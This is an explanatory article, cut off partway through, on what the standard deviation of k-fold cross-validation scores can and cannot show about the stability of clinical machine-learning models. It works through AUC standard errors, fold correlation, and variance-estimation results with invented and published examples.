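# What the spread of k-fold cross-validation scores can and cannot show about the stability of a clinical machine-learning model

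## What is the spread across folds, and why is it read as stability?

A clinical prediction model is a rule that turns a patient's data into an estimated risk or diagnosis. The data may be a few measurements, such as age and blood pressure, or a scan. The rule may be a regression equation or a machine-learning model, such as a neural network. British general practitioners use QRISK3 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease when deciding whether to offer a statin. Another model, CRASH, estimates the risk of death or severe disability after a traumatic brain injury. Researchers publish thousands of these models every year. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) judge the vast majority unsuitable for clinical use, partly because the samples are small and few teams test the models on new data.

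Readers often have only the numbers that the developers computed from their own patients. A typical results section reports a mean cross-validation score with a small standard deviation, such as 0.82 ± 0.02, and calls the model stable or robust. Whether the 0.02 supports that claim depends on what it measures.

### How cross-validation produces the number

The score is usually the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which statisticians also call the c-statistic. It is the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. To compute it, an analyst pairs every patient who had the outcome with every patient who did not, and counts the pairs in which the patient with the outcome has the higher predicted risk. Ties count as half. With n₁ patients who had the outcome and n₀ who did not:

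AUC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (n₁ × n₀)

Random guessing gets about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a steady AUC across folds does not show whether the model is well calibrated. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 30 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% go on to have the outcome. If every predicted risk were halved, the AUC would not change, but a patient who had been correctly given a risk of 20% would now be told 10%.

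A model tends to score better on the patients who supplied its training data than on new ones, because it has partly fitted patterns specific to them. Developers could set some patients aside for testing, but in a small dataset this leaves even less data for training and makes the score depend heavily on who is in the test group. K-fold cross-validation avoids this problem by using every patient for testing exactly once.

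Take an invented study of 300 patients at one hospital, 60 of whom had the outcome. With k = 5, the procedure runs like this:

1. The analyst divides the 300 patients at random into five groups, called folds, of 60 patients each. The division is stratified, meaning that each fold has the same share of patients with the outcome: 12 with it and 48 without.
2. The analyst puts fold 1 aside and runs the whole training procedure on the other 240 patients. That includes filling in missing values, choosing predictors, tuning the settings and fitting the model.
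3. The resulting model gives a predicted risk for each of the 60 patients in fold 1, and the analyst computes an AUC from the 12 × 48 = 576 pairs.
4. The analyst does the same with fold 2 put aside, then fold 3, and so on, starting the training afresh each time.
5. The analyst takes the mean and the standard deviation of the five AUCs.

Wilimitis and Walsh (2023), in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, recommend stratification for yes-or-no outcomes, because a random split can leave a fold with few or no patients who had the outcome. They also insist that steps such as imputation and predictor selection happen inside the cross-validation loop, using only the training patients.

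Suppose the five AUCs are 0.80, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80 and 0.84. Their mean is 0.82. Four of them are 0.02 from the mean and one equals it, so the squared distances add up to 0.0016. Dividing by k − 1 = 4 gives 0.0004, and the fold spread is the square root of that, 0.02.

The analyst then discards all five models and runs the training procedure once more, on all 300 patients. The hospital would use this sixth model, and none of the five AUCs belongs to it. Cross-validation evaluates the training procedure, meaning every step that turns a dataset into a model. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, borrow a phrase from the statistician Frank Harrell and call a model fitted to one dataset an "example model", because another sample of the same size would have produced a different one. It is therefore odd to say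 that "the model was stable across folds", because the similar scores belong to the five discarded models.

The number after the ± sign can also be mistaken for a standard error. A standard deviation across folds describes how far the five AUCs lie from one another. A standard error would describe how far the mean of 0.82 would move if someone repeated the whole study on 300 new patients from the same population. The textbook method for getting a standard error is to divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of observations, which here gives 0.02 / √5, or about 0.009. But this method assumes independent observations, and the five models share most of their training patients. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, warn that the standard deviation of fold scores is "not automatically an uncertainty interval". Reshuffling the same 300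 patients into new folds many times shows how much the score depends on the split, but it doesn't solve this problem because it adds no patients.

### The case for reading a low spread as stability

*How to develop a meaningful radiomic signature for clinical use* (Papanikolaou, Matos and Koh, 2020) states the claim clearly. It is a guide to radiomics, the field that extracts large numbers of measurements from medical images and uses them for prediction. With 50 to 100 patients, a single test set has perhaps 20 or 30 people in it and can easily, by chance, make a model look better or worse than it is. The guide suggests cross-validation instead, and asks researchers to report the standard deviation across the folds along with the mean, as a measure of "reproducibility and robustness". A figure caption reads: "Low standard deviations are reflecting stable and robust models". The guide adds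 that such models do not depend on the specific test set, and suggests that a model with a slightly worse mean and a much lower standard deviation may be the better choice.

This reading has some merit. Suppose the five AUCs in the example had been 0.93, 0.91, 0.55, 0.88 and 0.83. The mean would still be 0.82, but the fold spread would be 0.16, and the predictions in the third fold would have ranked patients barely better than chance. Someone ought to find out who those 60 patients were before anyone used the model. Perhaps many of them came from one ward or had a rarer form of the disease. The standard deviation reveals a problem that the mean alone would hide. If failing on one fold reveals a weakness, then a training procedure that does equally well on all five seems to have passed a test.

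Similar scores across folds are evidence only against problems that would have made the scores differ. Random folds from one hospital resemble each other by design. If the model relies on some peculiarity of that hospital's scanner, the peculiarity is present in all five folds and lowers none of the scores. With 12 outcomes per fold, chance may also produce a bad score or five similar ones. Papanikolaou and his co-authors wanted a separate test group as well as the folds, ideally from another institution, and regretted that only about 6% of 516 published models had been externally validated.

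Clinical researchers still make this inference, often more boldly than the guide did. In *Anti-GPIIIa antibody and CD4 count identify an autoimmune-enriched phenotype...*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a model of low platelet counts from 196 people with HIV, half of whom had low counts. Ten-fold cross-validation gave a mean AUC of 0.867 with a standard deviation of 0.055. "The low variability across folds confirms the model's stability and lack of overfitting," they wrote, though they also asked for external validation before clinical use. It is hard to call that variability low. The standard deviation is nearly three times the one in the invented example. With about 20 patients per fold, the AUC ranged from 0.79 to 0.96, and sensitivity, the share of true cases the model caught, ranged from 55.6% to 100%.

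The small fold spread does not support the remark about overfitting. Overfitting appears as a gap between the score on training patients and the score on new ones, and the spread can be small even when this gap is large, as long as the gap is similar in every fold. Liu and colleagues estimated the gap separately by resampling their patients and put it at 0.005. That estimate may have limits, but it is the relevant evidence on overfitting.

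Jabali, Almomani and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Based Computer-Aided Detection of Prostate Cancer Metastases in Bone Scintigraphy*, chose which model to recommend partly by how steady its scores were across folds. They compared fourteen neural networks on 600 bone scans, half of them showing metastases, using five stratified folds. One network had the highest mean AUC, 96.3 on a scale of 100. They preferred a closely related network with 96.0, partly because the first network's specificity, the share of normal scans it correctly identified, varied more between folds. The radiomics guide recommends much the same choice. However, each fold held only 60 normal scans, so misclassifying one more scan lowered a fold's specificity by 1.7 percentage points.

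Some teams combine the spread across folds with other checks of stability. *A hybrid ML-PBPK digital twin framework for clinically interpretable readmission risk*, which models hospital readmission in diabetes, reports AUCs between 0.673 and 0.689 across five folds. A bootstrap, which recomputes the score on many random resamples of the patients, gave an interval of 0.667 to 0.691. Small changes to the hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns, made little difference. The team took these results as strong evidence that the performance came from structure in the data and not from sampling noise. That may be right, but the performance was consistently modest, with an AUC of about 0.68.

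The most ambitious inference from steady scores is that a model will work in new settings. *Ensemble machine learning for predicting renal function decline in chronic kidney disease* reports an AUC of 0.87 ± 0.02 over multiple runs, with similarly small variation in other measures. It concludes that the model could perform reliably "in different operational and clinical scenarios", but repeated runs do not by themselves test the model in a different clinical scenario.

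### Four things "stable" can mean

The confusion is partly about vocabulary. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 publications and grouped the meanings of "robustness" into eight concepts. Some researchers meant steady performance over a range of hyperparameter values, while others meant good performance in other populations or care settings. A model could easily have one of these properties and lack the other.

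Four meanings of "stability" matter most for fold scores, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what someone would have to repeat to check each one.

"Stable" may mean that the performance estimate is precise, so that testing on new patients from the same population would again give an AUC near 0.82. For a cross-validated mean, checking this requires repeating the whole study with new patients, because the same 300 patients were used for both training and testing. The standard error would summarise how much the mean AUC varies across such repeats.

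Stability may mean that the predictions stay similar after retraining. Riley and colleagues ask how different the model and its predictions would be if the developers had drawn a different sample of the same size from the same population. Checking this requires retraining on new data and comparing each patient's predicted risk between models. Two models can have equal AUCs even when one predicts a 10% risk for a particular woman and the other predicts 30%.

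Stability may mean that the result does not depend on the analyst's choices. Analysts can check this by redoing the analysis with other defensible choices, but it matters a good deal which choices they vary. In *Unraveling immune-inflammation-aging network interactions*, Kang, Bi and colleagues (2026) used an ensemble of decision trees to predict lasting nerve pain after shingles in 480 patients. Varying the maximum depth of the trees had little effect, and they called the model "structurally robust". But when they dropped the 65 patients with gaps in the key variables, instead of filling the gaps with estimated values, the AUC fell from 0.919 to 0.657. Kang and colleagues say this happened because patients without the outcome were more likely to have gaps, and conclude that filling them in was necessary. Whether or not that explanation is right, the result depended heavily on how they handled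 missing data, which varying the tree depth did not test.

Finally, "stable" may mean that the model performs similarly in another hospital, region or year. Testing this requires patients from that setting. Baygin and colleagues point out that data pooled from several centres cannot support a claim about a new centre unless the analyst keeps whole centres out of the training data.

The five folds of the invented study supply only some of these repetitions:

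| Meaning of "stable" | What a check would repeat | What changes from one fold to another |
|---|---|---|
| Precise performance estimate | The study, on new patients from the same population | All 60 test patients, but within the same 300 |
| Similar predictions after retraining | The training, on a new sample of the same size | 60 of the 240 training patients |
| Indifference to the analyst's choices | The analysis, with other defensible choices | Nothing |
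| Similar performance elsewhere | The test, in another place or period | Nothing |

When fold 3 replaces fold 2 as the test set, the test patients change and the model changes slightly at the same time. Either change may cause a drop in AUC, and the standard deviation combines their effects.

Other methods can separate the two sources, and the share due to each depends on the performance measure. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, distinguish the model as a finished "product" from the model as the output of a "pipeline" that would have produced a different model from another sample. They show how to split the variance of a score in an independent validation sample into a part due to uncertainty in the model and a part due to the limited number of validation patients. In their case study, with one model and one validation sample, uncertainty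 in the model accounted for 12% of the variance in the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted risks. It accounted for 78% of the variance in the calibration slope, which indicates whether predicted risks are too extreme or not extreme enough.

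## How much spread should small folds produce by chance?

Even a single unchanging model would get different scores on the five folds, because each fold contains different patients. This variation depends mostly on the number of patients per fold, and a reader can estimate it from the patient counts and the mean score. For the invented study it is about 0.08, four times the reported fold spread of 0.02.

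### Calculating the expected spread

Accuracy, the share of patients whom a model classifies correctly, is the simplest case. Each classification is right or wrong, like the toss of a biased coin. If the true accuracy is p and the fold has n patients, the binomial distribution gives:

standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

With p = 0.80 and n = 60, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points, so a fold accuracy of 75% or 85% would not be unusual. The formula also works for sensitivity, where n counts only the patients with the outcome, and for specificity, where n counts only those without it. A true sensitivity of 80% has a standard error of 11.5 percentage points when a fold has 12 patients with the outcome. In the bone-scan study by Jabali and colleagues, each fold had 60 normal scans, so if a network's true specificity were 90%, its measured specificity would vary by about 3.9 points from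 fold to fold by chance.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) tested the binomial formula in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They retrained models on resampled data in three classification tasks, and the formula matched the observed variation in accuracy well.

The AUC needs a longer formula because it compares pairs of patients, and each patient appears in many pairs. In a fold of the invented study, each of the 12 patients with the outcome appears in 48 of the 576 pairs. If the model gives one of these patients a very low risk, it can misrank all 48 pairs, which can lower the AUC by up to 48/576, or 0.083.

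Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave radiologists a standard error that allows for this overlap. With θ for the true AUC, n₁ for the number of patients with the outcome and n₀ for the number without:

standard error = √{[θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₁ × n₀)}

Q₁ is the probability that two random patients with the outcome both get a higher predicted risk than one random patient without it. Q₂ is the probability that one random patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than two random patients without it. Both depend on how the predicted risks are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that simple approximations work well:

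Q₁ = θ / (2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ² / (1 + θ)

For one fold of the invented study, with θ = 0.82:

1. θ(1 − θ) is 0.148.
2. Q₁ is 0.695, which exceeds θ² by 0.0225. Multiplying by 11 gives 0.248.
3. Q₂ is 0.739, which exceeds θ² by 0.0665. Multiplying by 47 gives 3.126.
4. The three terms add up to 3.52. Dividing by 576 gives 0.0061, and the square root is 0.078.

The 576 pairs are about as informative as 24 independent pairs. If all 576 were independent, the standard error would be only 0.016 instead of 0.078. The shortage of patients with the outcome limits precision, so having 480 patients without the outcome in a fold, rather than 48, would only lower the standard error to 0.075.

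The same calculation for all 300 patients, 60 with the outcome and 240 without, gives 0.035, roughly the uncertainty expected from testing a finished model on 300 new patients. Clinical researchers use the formula this way when planning studies. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of acute lung failure, assumed an AUC of 0.75 with 41 patients in one group and 152 in the other. The standard error was 0.047, so even with all 193 patients, the uncertainty was more than twice the fold spread of 0.02.

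### Is 0.02 too small?

If five independent scores come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.078, their observed standard deviation will usually not be exactly 0.078. A chi-squared calculation shows how far it is likely to stray. The statistic is:

(k − 1) × (observed standard deviation)² / (expected standard deviation)²

A chi-square test can check whether the fold scores vary less than chance would predict. NIST's *Are the data consistent with a nominal standard deviation?*, a page in the US standards agency's engineering handbook, uses the same test to check whether silicon wafers vary more than their supplier claims. The statistic is the degrees of freedom times the observed variance, divided by the variance expected by chance. Here that is 4 × 0.0004 / 0.0061, or 0.26, and a value this low or lower has a probability of about 0.8%. In 95% of studies with this design,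 the standard deviation of the fold scores would lie between 0.027 and 0.13.

The figure of 0.8% is approximate. It assumes roughly normal scores, but Hanley and McNeil found in simulations that estimated AUCs are skewed towards 0.5. They considered the skew important when fewer than five of the independent pairs are expected to be misranked. Here the expected number is 18% of 24, or about four. The calculation also assumes independent folds, but the scores may be correlated because the folds share training patients. A positive correlation would make a low spread less surprising.

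The formula is an approximation. Hanley and McNeil chose a version that gives slightly too large a standard error at AUCs above 0.80. If the predicted risks instead follow two bell curves of equal width, after a suitable rescaling, the expected spread is 0.067 and the probability of seeing 0.02 or less rises to about 1.4%. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the formula with DeLong's method, which uses the full set of predictions, on 40 datasets. The two agreed closely, but the largest disagreements came from datasets with only 8 and 16 positive cases, so the formula may be less accurate for a fold with 12. It is reasonable to put the probability of a spread of 0.02 or less near 1%, but not to give a more precise figure.

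A spread of 0.02 would be ordinary in a larger study. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many patients. For an expected spread of 0.02 at the same outcome rate, each fold would need about 180 patients with the outcome and 720 without, or 4,500 patients in all, fifteen times as many as in the invented study.

### Five scores say little about a standard deviation

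The spread across folds is an estimate from very few numbers, though readers often treat it as a fixed property of the model. The chi-squared distribution also gives a confidence interval for the true standard deviation. The 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 2.87 times the observed standard deviation with five folds, and from 0.69 to 1.83 times with ten. On the same assumptions as before, an observed standard deviation of 0.02 from five folds is therefore compatible with a true value between 0.012 and 0.057.

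This makes it risky to follow the suggestion in the radiomics guide by Papanikolaou and colleagues to choose a model for its low spread. Suppose two models have the same true spread and an analyst tests them on separate patients, with five folds each. One observed standard deviation will be at least double the other about one time in five. Models tested on the same folds are affected by the same chance differences among patients, so their spreads should agree better, but a modest difference is still weak evidence that their true spreads differ.

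*A Tiered 3D CNN Framework for Forensic Sex Estimation from CBCT* shows how much the spread across folds can vary between runs. It trained neural networks to determine a person's sex from three-dimensional skull scans. For one version of the network, it ran five-fold cross-validation three times on the same data, changing only the random seeds for the split and the training. The mean balanced accuracy was 88.7%, 88.3% and 86.0%, and the standard deviation across folds was 4.6, 2.1 and 3.9 points. A team that had done only the second run would have reported almost the same mean as a team that had done only the first, but less than half the spread.

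### More folds mean a larger spread

The number of folds is the analyst's choice, and it changes the spread mechanically. More folds mean fewer test patients in each one, so the individual scores become noisier. For the 300 patients of the invented study, with the AUC held at 0.82, the formula gives:

| Number of folds | Patients per fold, with and without the outcome | Expected spread by chance |
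|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 and 120 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 12 and 48 | 0.078 |
| 10 | 6 and 24 | 0.111 |
| 20 | 3 and 12 | 0.160 |

Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case, because every fold is a single patient. A one-patient fold has no AUC, and its accuracy is either 0 or 1. If the model classifies 240 of 300 patients correctly, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 300 folds is 0.40, however stable the model is.

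The number of folds affects the precision of the mean much less than it affects the spread. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) reports that, at a sample size of 250, going from five folds to ten reduced the total variance of a cross-validated AUC by only about 2%, from 0.0001039 to 0.0001020. Ten-fold cross-validation also trains each model on more patients, which may improve the scores a little. Two teams could get nearly the same mean with nearly the same precision and still report quite different spreads, only because one used five folds and the other ten.

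In the platelet study by Liu and colleagues, each fold had only about ten patients with low platelet counts and ten without. With folds that small, chance alone would give a spread of about 0.085 at the study's AUC of 0.867. The observed spread of 0.055 is somewhat lower, but well within the range that chance could produce with ten scores. It is therefore not evidence for or against the model's stability, although Liu and colleagues took it as confirmation of stability.

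### What simulations found

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, warned brain-imaging researchers about these errors. Across 642 studies in that field, the median sample size was 89. Varoquaux simulated datasets with two groups, trained a simple classifier with a true accuracy of about 75%, and compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. After 1,000 repetitions, the errors had a clear pattern. The table gives the range that held about 90% of them, combining the simulations with results from real brain images:

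| Sample size | Error in cross-validated accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 percentage points |
| 100 | ±10 |
| 300 | ±6 |
| 1,000 | ±3 |

The binomial formula alone gives ±7 points for 100 cases, which Varoquaux regarded as a best case. To test whether unstable training caused the errors, Varoquaux replaced the trained classifier with the best possible rule, worked out from the known process that generated the data. The errors were very similar even though this rule was the same in every fold, so they must have come from which cases happened to be in the test data.

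In these simulations, error bars based on the folds were too narrow. With 100 cases and leave-one-out cross-validation, the standard formula gave ±7.4 points when the actual error was ±10.3. With 50 random splits, it gave ±2.0 when the actual error was ±8.1, because the formula counts each reuse of the same cases as new information. *Validating the Validation* (2019), a reanalysis of models that predict the biological activity of molecules, adapted the simulations from accuracy to AUC and also found that error bars around cross-validated means were often too narrow.

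*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) reports a more encouraging result about the mean score. It measured how much precision an analyst gains by splitting the same data repeatedly, holding out a different random 20% for testing each time. In a simulated regression task, 200 splits made the mean score of a simple linear method as precise as a single test on a set about five times larger. This is about what one would expect from testing on all the data instead of a fifth of it. For a method whose fit changed more from one training set to the next, the equivalent test set was 15 times larger. On real data, the gain reached a factor of about 11 after 20 splits.

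Eve and colleagues subtracted each model's true performance before measuring the variance, so these gains concern only the noise from testing, not real differences in performance between the retrained models. More splits make the mean more precise, but the individual scores remain just as scattered because each still comes from a small test set.

### A study with 17 patients per fold

In *HUCSR-Net*, Velandia and Florez (2026) trained a neural network to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, on CT scans from 86 patients at a hospital in Bogotá, half of whom had an embolism. Each of the five folds held about 17 patients, eight or nine with an embolism, and they noted that reclassifying one patient could shift the AUC by 3 to 5 percentage points. By the Hanley-McNeil formula, a fold of this size has a standard error of about 0.13 at an AUC of 0.70, so a score of 0.57 or 0.83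 would not be unusual.

In one fold, the AUC moved between 0.47 and 0.70 during training. The fold contained the same patients throughout, so the AUC changed because the model's predictions changed. The small number of patients made the effect of those changes larger, but it could not have produced the swings on its own. Velandia and Florez were therefore only partly right to attribute such swings to the small number of validation patients and not to instability of the model.

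The five AUCs in their results table seem much steadier, lying between 0.65 and 0.70 with a standard deviation of only 0.017, but each comes from the best fold of a separate experiment. Picking the best fold each time removes the low scores that would have widened the spread. In the same five rows, sensitivity ranges from 14% to 100% and specificity from 1% to 93%. The AUC could stay steady because it does not depend on the cut-off between a positive and a negative result.

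Velandia and Florez also scored each series of images separately, although one patient could have several. Counting series as if they were patients would understate the expected spread. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, a meta-analysis that used the Hanley-McNeil formula, includes a similar warning about studies with several lesions per patient.

### Interpreting a high, ordinary or very low spread

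A spread well above the expected value is worth investigating. The earlier invented set of AUCs with one fold at 0.55 had a standard deviation of 0.16, and chance would produce a spread that large only about 0.3% of the time. The patients in the weak fold may differ from the others, or training may occasionally fail. Eve and colleagues found such failures when they trained two language models to rate customer reviews. One model scored higher in most single-split comparisons but had a slightly lower average, because it learned very little on a few splits.

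Repeating the split with new seeds can help distinguish a real problem from bad luck. In the skull-scan study, one fold scored 82.9% while the other four scored above 86%. Its patients were similar in age and sex ratio to those in the other folds, and under new seeds the weakest score came from a different fold, which suggests the low score was due to chance.

Some spread between folds is expected by chance and is worth subtracting before blaming the model. In *Cross-disorder Learning of Imaging-derived Joint Mophometric Markers in Alzheimer's and Parkinson's Diseases*, Zhao and Gutman (2026) saw the AUC vary substantially across four folds and warned that a model may have learned noise, such as differences between scanning sites. Their Alzheimer's comparison included 561 people, or about 140 per fold. With equal groups and an AUC of 0.85, folds of that size would have a spread of about 0.03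 by chance.

An ordinary spread, near 0.08 in the invented study, provides almost no information about stability. Suppose that retraining made the model's true AUC vary with a standard deviation of 0.03, independently of the test noise. The expected fold spread would rise from 0.078 to 0.084, a difference too small to detect from five scores.

A very low spread is harder to explain. Model stability can't account for it, because even five identical copies of one model would give a spread of about 0.08 when tested on different patients. It could be luck, since around eight in 1,000 studies of this design would get 0.02 or less, and their researchers might be the most eager to report it. The number after the ± sign may also be a standard error, or the standard deviation of the means from several repeats, instead of the fold spread. Or the researchers may have selected their best runs.

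The expected spread is also smaller when the AUC is very high. With the same 12 and 48 patients per fold, it falls to 0.029 at an AUC of 0.98, so a small spread is not surprising there, although an AUC that high may be. This cannot explain a small spread at an AUC of 0.82. In that case, a reader should ask for the five separate AUCs and check whether the same patient could be in both the training and test data, or whether information from the test patients could have leaked into the training data.

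## Can the spread across folds give a valid error bar?

The usual error bar for the mean score is the spread of the fold scores divided by the square root of the number of folds, which is about 0.009 in the invented study. This error bar is too narrow when the fold scores are positively correlated, as they usually are. No formula based on a single run of cross-validation can correct this for every kind of data, although some methods do much better than the usual one.

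The correlation arises because each patient affects the mean score both as a test case and through the models that the patient helps to train, as *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* describes. With five folds, each patient helps to train four models. If the 300 patients happened to include several who looked very ill but recovered, those patients would distort most of the models, and several fold scores would fall together. Another sample of 300 might include no such patients and give five better scores. Comparing the five folds does not reveal an error they share.

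### How shared error narrows the error bar

Imagine repeating the whole study many times, each time with 300 new patients. Let V be the variance of one fold's score over these repetitions, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two folds. Because the assignment to folds is random, V is the same for every fold and ρ is the same for every pair. If ρ is not negative, each score has three parts:

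fold score = long-run average + shared error + the fold's own error

The shared error is the same in every fold of one study and has a variance of ρV. The folds' own errors are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of (1 − ρ)V. The rest takes three steps:

1. The spread measures how far the scores lie from their mean. The shared error moves the scores and their mean by the same amount, so it cancels out. The expected squared spread is therefore V(1 − ρ).
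2. Averaging K folds divides the variance of their own errors by K but leaves the shared error as it was. The variance of the mean is ρV + (1 − ρ)V/K, which equals V[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K.
3. The usual formula divides the squared spread by K, which gives V(1 − ρ)/K on average. The true standard error is larger than the usual error bar by a factor of √{[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / (1 − ρ)}.

With K = 5 and ρ = 0.2, the usual error bar is too narrow by a factor of √(1.8 / 0.8) = 1.5.

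The patient counts in the invented study imply a standard deviation of about 0.078 for one fold's AUC. If that value stays fixed and only the correlation changes, the formulas give:

| Correlation between folds (ρ) | Expected spread | Usual error bar | True standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.078 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 0.1 | 0.074 | 0.033 | 0.041 |
| 0.2 | 0.070 | 0.031 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.060 |

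As the correlation between fold scores rises, the scores agree more closely but their mean becomes less certain. Close agreement between correlated scores therefore does not show that the mean is precise.

Correlation does little to explain the reported spread of 0.02, though. A correlation of 0.2 raises the probability of a spread that low from about 0.8% to 1.2%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it only to about 3%.

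Another way to express the loss is as the number of independent folds that would be equally informative about the mean. Five folds with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 5 / 1.8, or about 2.8, independent folds. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) uses this kind of calculation but warns that a single correlation does not fully describe how folds depend on each other. It also raises a separate problem in small samples, where a hidden subgroup of patients may be spread unevenly across the training sets, so each model learns from a somewhat different population.

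### Why one run cannot supply the correlation

The spread of the fold scores depends on both the variance V of each score and the correlation ρ between scores, so the same spread can correspond to different standard errors of the mean. With five folds, an expected spread of 0.07 could come from uncorrelated scores with a standard deviation of 0.07 each, which gives a standard error of 0.031. It could also come from scores with a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.099 each, which gives a standard error of 0.077.

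One might hope to do better with the results of all 300 patients than with five fold scores. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that this does not work in general. Their proof concerns scores that average a loss over patients. A loss is a penalty for one prediction, such as 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a correct one. With n patients in all and m in each fold, the main steps are:

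1. The variance of the mean loss depends on three unknown quantities: the variance of one patient's loss (σ²), the covariance between two patients in the same fold (ω), and the covariance between two patients in different folds (γ). It equals [σ² + (m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ] / n.
2. An analyst can compute three matching averages from the data: the average squared loss, the average product of two losses from the same fold, and the average product of two losses from different folds. Their expected values are σ² + μ², ω + μ² and γ + μ², where μ is the unknown true mean loss.
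3. To reproduce the variance, the analyst must give these averages the weights 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. These weights add up to 1, so the result also contains an unwanted μ².
4. The μ² cancels only if the weights add up to 0. No weights can satisfy both requirements.

Bengio and Grandvalet also ruled out more complicated functions of the losses. Estimating μ² by squaring the observed mean does not help either, because the weighted sum in step 3 already equals that square, and subtracting one from the other leaves exactly zero. The underlying difficulty is that the analyst wants the variance of the mean score but has observed the mean score only once. Dividing the same patients into new folds does not produce an independent second observation.

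Even with two folds, the scores can be correlated. The two training sets have no patients in common, but each one is the test set for the model trained on the other.

The theorem rules out only an estimator that is unbiased for every possible distribution of data. Estimators that are slightly biased, or that work under extra assumptions, are still possible, so it matters how large the error from ignoring the covariances can be. In simulations of linear regression with 30 predictors and ten folds, Bengio and Grandvalet found that the covariance between folds contributed a great deal to the variance in small samples but little in large ones, because every large training set produced nearly the same model. When the data contained outliers, the covariance contributed about as much as the patients' individual variation, even with 20 observations per coefficient.

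### Nadeau and Bengio's correction

A common remedy is to assume a value for the correlation. Nadeau and Bengio proposed in 2003 to set it equal to the share of patients in the test set, which is 0.2 when an analyst tests on 60 patients out of 300. The reasoning is easiest to follow for repeated random splits. Two random test groups of 60 have 12 patients in common on average, a fifth of each group. If the model never changed, those common patients alone would give the scores a correlation of 0.2. With J splits, the corrected formula is:

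standard error = spread × √(1/J + test patients / training patients)

For five folds, the spread is multiplied by √(1/5 + 60/240), or 0.67, instead of 0.45. The multiplier is again 1.5 times as large.

In the invented study, the correction raises the standard error from 0.009 to 0.013, still far below 0.035, the approximate standard error for testing one finished model on 300 new patients. The correction multiplies the fold spread, so it cannot fix a spread that is too low because of luck or selection. With the usual multiplier for five scores, the corrected 95% interval for the AUC would run from 0.78 to 0.86. An interval based on the patient counts is more believable and would run from about 0.75 to 0.89.

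The assumed correlation also fits ordinary cross-validation less well, because the test folds have no patients in common. If the same model were tested on every fold, the fold scores would be uncorrelated and the usual formula would need no correction. Any correlation within a single run therefore comes from the training, and it may be smaller or larger than 0.2. Theory gives little help in choosing the value, and *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026) describes the link between models with overlapping training sets as "notoriously difficult to quantify".

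### The mean score describes an average over many models

An error bar must also refer to a clearly defined quantity. A hospital wants to know how well the sixth model, fitted to all 300 patients, will perform. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, show that the cross-validated mean estimates this less well than it estimates the average performance of models trained the same way on many samples of this size.

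Their proof is for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise. The true error of a fitted model depends on its coefficients, while the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the observed outcomes and the model's fitted values. When the predictor values are fixed, the coefficients and the residuals are statistically independent. A sample that happens to produce a poor model is therefore no more likely to produce a poor cross-validated score. An analyst could judge the fitted model just as well by the score from another dataset with the same predictor values and newly drawn outcomes.

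This complete independence holds only in the linear case. In simulations of logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the cross-validated error and the true error of the fitted model. With ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero, the correlation reached about 0.15, which is still weak. A team whose 300 patients happened to produce a bad model could hardly tell from the cross-validated mean.

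The width of the interval was a larger problem than the choice of target. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 observations with 1,000 predictors, only four of which had any effect. Even the best possible classifier would have been wrong 20% of the time. They fitted a penalised logistic regression, ran ten-fold cross-validation and calculated a 90% interval by applying the usual formula to the 90 individual errors. Over 1,000 repetitions, the interval missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals should have been about 1.6 times as wide.

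Studies of gene activity or radiomics often have far more predictors than patients, as in this example with 1,000 predictors for 90 patients. The usual intervals did better in easier settings. In logistic regression with 100 observations and 20 predictors, they missed the fitted model's true error 14% to 18% of the time. In linear regression with 20 predictors, coverage remained poor until the sample reached about 400. Bates and colleagues expect the usual intervals to work better with more observations per predictor and with stronger penalties on complex models, so the intervals' accuracy depends on the training procedure as well as the number of patients.

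### Estimating the variance from held-out folds

Bates and colleagues also propose a way to measure how far a cross-validated error tends to lie from the truth. They call it nested cross-validation, but it is different from the usual procedure of that name, which tunes a model in an inner loop. Their scheme works like this:

1. The analyst sets one fold aside and runs cross-validation on the remaining folds, which gives an estimated error.
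2. The analyst fits a model to all the remaining patients and measures its error on the fold set aside.
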